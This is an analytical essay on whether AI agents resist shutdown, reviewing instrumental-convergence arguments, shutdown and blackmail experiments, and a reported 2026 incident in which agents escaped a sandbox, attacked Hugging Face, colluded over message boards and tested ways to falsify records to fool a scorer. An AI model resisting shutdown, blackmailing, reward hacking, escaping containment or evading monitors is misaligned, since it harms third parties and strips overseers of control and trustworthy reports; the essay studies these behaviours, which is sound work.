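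Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is close to Omohundro's point about shared steps. Bostrom lists five such steps: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, thinking better, developing technology and gaining resources. Bostrom starts from much the same idea as Pinker, that intelligence doesn't bring motives with it, so Pinker's point is no objection to his argument. Bostrom derives self-preservation from having a goal and planning how to achieve it.

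### Three cases out of four

A small example shows why the argument can seem to work for almost any goal. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw the value of each outcome at random from the same distribution. If there are no ties, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

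In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. They swap the values an agent places on different outcomes and count how many of the rearrangements favour each action. An action that leaves more options open is favoured by at least as many rearrangements as one that leaves fewer. Shutdown leaves only one state, so relatively few rearrangements usually favour it.

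The result depends on its assumptions, however. Suppose the agent that stays on can't choose between B, C and D, and instead gets one of them at random with equal probability. It then has to compare A with the average of the other three. If the distribution is symmetric, staying on is better only half the time, because its advantage came from being able to choose. Resisting shutdown may also reduce the value the agent gets. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting subtracts 0.25, an agent with a free choice of B, C and D should resist in only about half of cases.

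Thorstad raises a deeper problem with counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Turner and colleagues' method then implies that most agents would prefer Dreamland. In the small example, a designer could offer nine ways of being off, each with a different coloured light, and staying on would then be best in only three cases out of 12. One could reasonably answer that an agent would hardly care about the colour of the light, so the nine outcomes should count as one. But then the values are not independent random draws, and the count alone no longer predicts what the agent will do.

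### Trained goals, short tasks and systems without final goals

Developers don't draw goals at random either. The philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, but he assumes random goals to see what follows. He finds that a rational agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more options later. He does not find that it would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or gather resources. The three-in-four result doesn't contradict him, because it concerns one decision in which staying on happens to keep more options open.

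When readers objected to how he distributed probability over desires, Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead. The question is fair because anyone who says that "most goals" favour survival needs a way to count goals. Even the bias towards keeping goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

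Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the random draw of reward functions more like real training. In their model, training settles how an agent behaves in the situations it covers, and every reward function that fits those situations is equally likely to govern its behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and isn't more likely to steal it because there are many other bad things to do with a snake. Language models also carry lessons over to new cases, so this is a strong objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely. But agents sometimes carry over the wrong lesson, as when agents trained to collect a coin in the game CoinRun ran past it after it was moved.

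Many tasks are also bounded. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources, the milk would arrive later. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly objects that a person asked to get a coffee doesn't start by accumulating the world's resources. Both examples count heavily against unlimited resource-seeking but less against resistance to shutdown, because an agent on a short errand still has a reason to stay on until it finishes.

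Drexler objects that Bostrom's thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to every system that can reason about them, and he complains in *AI Prospects* that many discussions drop this condition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that the usual scenarios assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas a language model picks a plausible continuation of the conversation. But an agent that works towards a goal for the length of a job may satisfy Drexler's condition during that time.

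An agent with goals doesn't pursue everything that would help it achieve them. Thorstad says money would serve many of his own aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that a request to shut down carries information. His dog drops what it finds in the street when told to, even though it would rather eat it. An AI agent that cared about what people want would likewise treat an urgent request as a sign that carrying on could turn out badly. In the four-outcome example, the request would lower the values of B, C and D.

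*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more modest version of the thesis. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and proves results that don't depend on the reward structure Turner and colleagues assume. But he shows that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. The thesis predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and no current system has such a chance. Tarsney points out that the worry requires only that people can't be very confident, before release, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. Thorstad asks for a much stronger argument, one showing that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and the existing arguments don't show this. But a shop deciding whether to give an agent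 access to its bank account can reasonably act on the weaker claim.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether models would let someone interrupt their work. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

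As Thorstad recounts, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

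Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted only immediate compliance.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
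| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the task | 100% |

The measure treated even a brief delay as a failure, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. In many of those runs, it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

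Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first version and 89% of the much smaller number in the second. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking a key will end the game. Most players would look for a way around it. One reader objected that the second set of instructions was already clear, since a student told to let someone take their pen during a quiz wouldn't hide it. That is true of ordinary quizzes, but because the models' reasoning treated the notice as a possible part of the puzzle, these runs are poor evidence of what they would do if it treated the shutdown as real.

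Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified instructions did not eliminate resistance to shutdown, and they worked less well than the DeepMind wording when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them. Even with compliance in all 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The DeepMind researchers conclude that the test reveals a risk of accidents more than a model with its own agenda. Thorstad is also cautious, noting that nobody would have been seriously harmed if the models had stayed on, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. Those points weaken any claim that AI systems in general resist shutdown, but they are less reassuring for a company that uses Grok 4.

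### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models a stronger reason to avoid shutdown and a much more harmful way to do so. In one scenario, the model ran the email system of a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers and measured how often each threatened to expose the affair.

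In the version where the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office, because the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown and had put the compromising information where the model would find it. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

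The rate of blackmail also seemed to depend on whether the model thought the scenario was real. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This makes a low rate in the laboratory harder to interpret, because a model that recognises tests could look safer in them than it is. But the model reached its own conclusion in each run, so the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways that affected the result.

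In some well-known demonstrations, researchers gave the model a motive. Quanta Magazine describes a test by Apollo Research in which a chatbot appeared to copy itself to escape replacement. The researchers had told it to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that "Nothing else matters". A result like this shows that a model can find a harmful means to an assigned goal, but it isn't evidence that the model developed a wish to survive.

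In the most revealing variation of its test, Anthropic removed the assigned goal and told the model that its replacement would have exactly the same goals, so the company's aims would not suffer. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. A reader cited this result against the DeepMind explanation, because the models were not in the middle of a maths test that they needed to finish. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

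In 2026 researchers at the University of California studied a related behaviour they call peer preservation, in which models act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports that the behaviour became more common when the models knew the scenario included other models. The researchers suggested that the models may have picked up a human tendency to protect others, or a general aversion to harming other agents.

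### What four explanations predict

At least four explanations could account for these results, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should reduce resistance | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Saying that shutdown comes first | A threat to wipe the model |
| Imitation of people and fictional characters | Removing dramatic cues from the scenario | Whether the model has a task to finish |
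| Habits rewarded in training | Letting the model finish, or rewarding it for stopping | What will replace the model |
| Reasoning from a goal | Achieving the goal, or a trusted successor that will pursue it | Dramatic cues |

Unclear instructions explain the DeepMind results and most of Palisade's well, but they are a poor explanation for the blackmail, because Anthropic's models could identify threatening someone with exposure as wrong without a rule about priorities.

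Imitation explains the blackmail better. Language models learn to continue stories, and a machine that knows a secret about the person about to shut it down is a familiar kind of story. Imitation also fits peer preservation, because saving another model usually doesn't help with the task, while people in human writing often take risks for their friends. The DeepMind test is evidence against imitation as the whole explanation, because threatening to wipe the model did not reduce compliance at all. But the researchers added that threat only to the clarified instructions, so a clear order may have overridden a tendency that would have appeared without one.

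Habits from training could explain why the most capable models resisted so often in Palisade's test. Developers reward these models for finishing tasks despite obstacles, and the models may treat a mid-task shutdown as another obstacle. Nanda and a member of the Palisade team later agreed that much of the behaviour came from something like a push to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive. Such a habit can spread beyond the situations where training rewarded it, as the experiments on reward hacking showed.

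One way to test this explanation is to follow a model through training, as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does with OLMo-3. The study puts six kinds of question about behaviour such as self-preservation to versions of the model saved during training. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as instrumental reasoning. If reinforcement learning creates the habit, the share of answers counted this way should rise as that training proceeds. The method is practical to repeat on many versions, but it measures what a model writes, not what it does when someone tries to switch it off.

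Gemini complied fully once it had finished its task, which also fits the idea that models resist shutdown in order to achieve a goal. That idea is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's scenario, where the replacement had the same goal, because a model that cared only about the goal should have welcomed a better successor. Models that distrusted the company's description of the replacement could still have been reasoning from their goal, but those that called self-preservation critical without saying what it was for probably weren't.

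These causes can also combine. A habit of finishing tasks could make a model look for ways around an interruption, and it could use a method learned from stories about machines. Distinguishing the causes matters mainly because they need different fixes. A customer can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but changing a habit may require the developer to train the model on thousands of interrupted tasks. Thorstad supports more training on shutdown requests for this reason.

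### Does it matter whether the deception is real?

Boudry doesn't think any of this behaviour shows that AI systems have interests of their own. In *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that training produces "merely the appearance of deception" in some language models, just as a chatbot that declares its undying love gives only the appearance of romance. He concedes that the appearance can still be worrying if a system copies how deceptive people behave.

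That argument concedes most of what matters for safety. If an agent sends an executive a real threat, the executive suffers whether the agent wanted to survive or was continuing the plot of a thriller. Mitchell, who doubts that models have any will to live, says that even a system that is only playing a role could have catastrophic effects if people gave it access to their bank accounts. A reader of Boudry's essay made the more general point that a system can act against people's interests without malice if it is competent at a badly chosen task.

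Motives still matter for predicting what a system will do next. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one of its authors distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. Narrow convergence means that a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt the task it has just been given. General convergence means that training has made the model seek to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, which would count as a drive. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. It would make the model "a powerful and dangerous tool", while a goal that persisted across settings would make it a dangerous agent in its own right.

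A critic in the same discussion thought the distinction offered little safety. Even if a model had a different goal in each session and no lasting self, it could conclude each time that staying on would help, and people would see the same resistance repeatedly. The author replied that the distinction matters because people could then control the goals. If models obey plain-language limits, an operator can instruct them to put shutdown above every task.

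The experiments support the author on current models, most of which complied when the instructions were clear enough. But the critic is right that operators can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. For example, an instruction to allow shutdown wouldn't stop an agent from misleading the person who decides whether to shut it down. He expects the pressure towards such behaviour to grow as developers train models on longer tasks. Researchers could test this disagreement by writing one general rule, such as never doing anything the operator would object to, and checking whether it prevents behaviour that the rule doesn't name.

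### What it costs to make a system indifferent to shutdown

Some researchers would rather remove the reason to resist shutdown than rely on instructions. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter games. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. After training, they chose almost at random between the game lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got.

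The method worked in these simple games, but Thorstad points out that it can reduce what an agent achieves. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent would extend the game and collect ten. An indifferent agent would extend it half the time and collect an average of 5.5. The gap grows with the value of the extra time, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss.

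Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and thinks people should establish how serious the shutdown problem is before accepting the loss. Customers may decide sooner, because a shop that compared the two kinds of agent would see at once that one settled more refunds. The shop might go years without an emergency in which the other's indifference to shutdown was useful.

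## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: how developers and customers responded

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds might go years without an emergency involving that agent.

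OpenAI published a technical report in August that dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data or products. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly disclosed its part in the attack the next day.

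### What the agents were after

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system.

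METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some coordinated others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

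Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and about 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by that interest. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents wanted a passing score. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

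Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed more restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

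The agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts show them testing these methods on a small scale. Their target was the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

METR's findings about motives are provisional. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its staff to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it. METR had no access to the research model that ran the other 95%. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

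### A lasting project without a lasting self

The research model's training can explain the attack without any appeal to evolution. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that it had rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a good score. In another, an agent gave itself full control of its computer to change the time on a social media post, as the task required. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one training run. Researchers have seen this kind of reward hacking in laboratory experiments, but here it happened in a company's ordinary training.

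The agents' behaviour is also evidence against a survival drive. Many volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the others useful information. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote, "Sacrifice rational." It and several other volunteers already thought their own scores were close to worthless, so their choice wasn't purely selfless. Still, a system that wanted above all to keep running should not have agreed.

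The agents may have cared about more than their assigned tasks. They shared discoveries with agents that had different tasks, and 21 of the 100 whose motives METR analysed showed an interest in helping their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. They may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions. The investigation doesn't show that the agents would still help one another when none of them had a task to finish. Researchers could test this to find out whether the helping amounts to a drive.

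Drexler's proposal for AI services relies partly on the idea that no service needs a goal that outlasts its task. In the attack, the agent that set up the main message board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more time. The cheating project therefore continued after individual agents stopped. Many temporary agents together did much of what people had feared from a single lasting one, including collecting passwords and other means of access useful for many goals. The attack does not refute Krier's doubts about a single entity with its own drives.

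Amodei overstates the agents' devotion when he calls them "a fanatically devoted collective" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). METR found that some agents tried to back out of promises, quarrelled over shared equipment or cancelled a risky experiment to protect their own score, though they still cooperated well enough to do harm.

### The warnings OpenAI had

The behaviour had begun by 8 May, when an agent that could not open some linked files tried to get onto the internet to finish a spreadsheet task. By 26 May other agents had succeeded in getting online, and an internal team had noticed some of the activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked a shared system offline. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

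Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

These warnings are a problem for the market argument even without considering customers. OpenAI was in effect the user of its own agents. It wanted them to stay within bounds, could see far more of their behaviour than any customer could, and could stop them at once. Wanting a controllable system was not enough, because the people who saw the early signs did not recognise how serious they were.

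OpenAI's figures on its products are more favourable to the market argument. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI had left these safeguards out of the July tests to measure the models' full abilities, and it had given some agents far more computing power than customers can buy. So the systems it sells may be much better controlled than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But customers can judge only the product with its safeguards, so their satisfaction is little evidence of how the underlying model behaves without those safeguards.

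Customers want agents that keep working on difficult jobs, and this demand may have contributed to what went wrong in July. OpenAI describes persistence as crucial for complex tasks, but it also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

### What OpenAI paused and locked away

OpenAI restricted its agents both before and after the break-in. The dates come from its technical report and METR's investigation.

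| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Took offline the shared system that agents had broken into, and revoked their access to it |
| 5–6 July | Blocked the weakness they had used, limited the requests that agents could make, and paused some tests until 7 July |
| 20 July | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and took its first containment measures |
| After the attack | Moved the research model into restricted storage and stopped even its own researchers from using it |
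| 26 August | Published a plan for tighter security, closer monitoring, more alignment work and a stronger process for handling incidents |

The August plan includes more chain-of-thought monitoring, which Krier had cited as a hopeful sign. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company already used that system in its products, but the agents in the July tests ran without it.

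OpenAI locked away the research model, which only partly fits Krier's argument. He expects companies to hold back a system that oversteps its instructions, because customers don't want one. But OpenAI had never intended to release this model, so it lost no planned sales by holding it back.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because it took part in the attack and was still publicly available when METR published its findings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model was comparable to Sol in scale, so size alone doesn't distinguish the model OpenAI locked away from the one it sells. OpenAI's main reassurance is that customers get Sol with safeguards that the tests left out.

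### Did customers bring this about?

Customer pressure does not seem to explain these changes. OpenAI began containment on 20 July, a day before it told the public that its agents were involved, so customers could not have demanded it. OpenAI also reported no effect on its customers, whereas we might expect lost sales, or at least threats to leave, if they had forced the changes.

The attack doesn't seem to have discouraged people from paying for AI in general. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Market discipline would mean that OpenAI's customers switched to Anthropic because of the attack, and these results don't show whether any did.

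Customers may still have influenced the later steps. A company can act because it fears losing customers, even before any leave, and OpenAI published its August plan after weeks of publicity. But the victim was a third party, and buyers have little reason to punish this kind of externality.

Pressure from regulators is also a weak explanation for OpenAI's first steps, since the company took them before its role was public. There seems to be no public evidence that a regulator or an insurer forced any of the later changes.

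Staff may have had more influence, since they can see training and internal tests and customers can't. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said slowing down had been a major topic inside the company for weeks, but his remark doesn't show who persuaded whom.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's managers reacted to what their own tests and investigations had found. They may have been worried about safety, lawsuits, future sales or all of these, and we can't tell from the dates which mattered most. The response is evidence that AI companies will sometimes restrict systems that overstep, but much weaker evidence that buyers make them do it.

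Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. We can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many agents were running.

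### Why Amodei asked for coordination

Amodei writes in his essay that the attack and the growing role of AI in building its own successors convinced him the industry must slow down. He accepts that the attack did little economic damage, but worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

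Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need agreement from rivals, and Amodei says coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

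The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces on his website, also says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this pressure works. Two developers each decide whether to pause or race, and the table gives one developer's profit before subtracting the cost of any accident.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
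|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 7 | 3 |
| Developer races | 9 | 6 |

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Now suppose a developer that races also bears an expected cost from accidents, such as damages or lost customers. If that cost is below 2, the developer still races, and if it is above 3, the developer pauses even when its rival doesn't. Between 2 and 3, its best choice is to do what its rival does, so two developers that both want a pause could still keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop.

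Krier's argument holds only if companies lose enough to restrain themselves. As with the decision to drop a human reviewer, that depends on how much of the harm falls on the company and how much on others. Amodei's proposal makes most sense when the company's losses are moderate. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar result in a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the preprint's four possible situations, both sides prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat.

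OpenAI paused some of its tests on its own in July, but only for about two days. That doesn't show it would stop for a year, when it would lose much more ground to rivals. A long pause would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies to address this. He also wants governments to help with competition law, which generally prevents rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

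Amodei's own interests make his testimony less convincing. Karpf agrees with him that a commercial race is dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning it. A slowdown that applied to every company could protect the leader. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that xAI, whose head Elon Musk endorsed the essay, had raised $20 billion to expand. A company that raises money while calling for a slowdown may be insincere, or it may sincerely want one but expect its rivals to keep racing.

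In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei argues that competition can also help, through a "Race to the Top" that uses "market-like forces". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his own experience as an employer, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks even Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", so copying it would not make the other companies safe.

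Outlook India reports that Musk thinks research itself is unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would protect customers from a new model that overstepped, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI was already withholding the model behind most of that attack from the public.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. Amodei now also asked for legislation, including mandatory testing and audits, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such rules could cover a company's training and internal use of AI, where its customers have no say.
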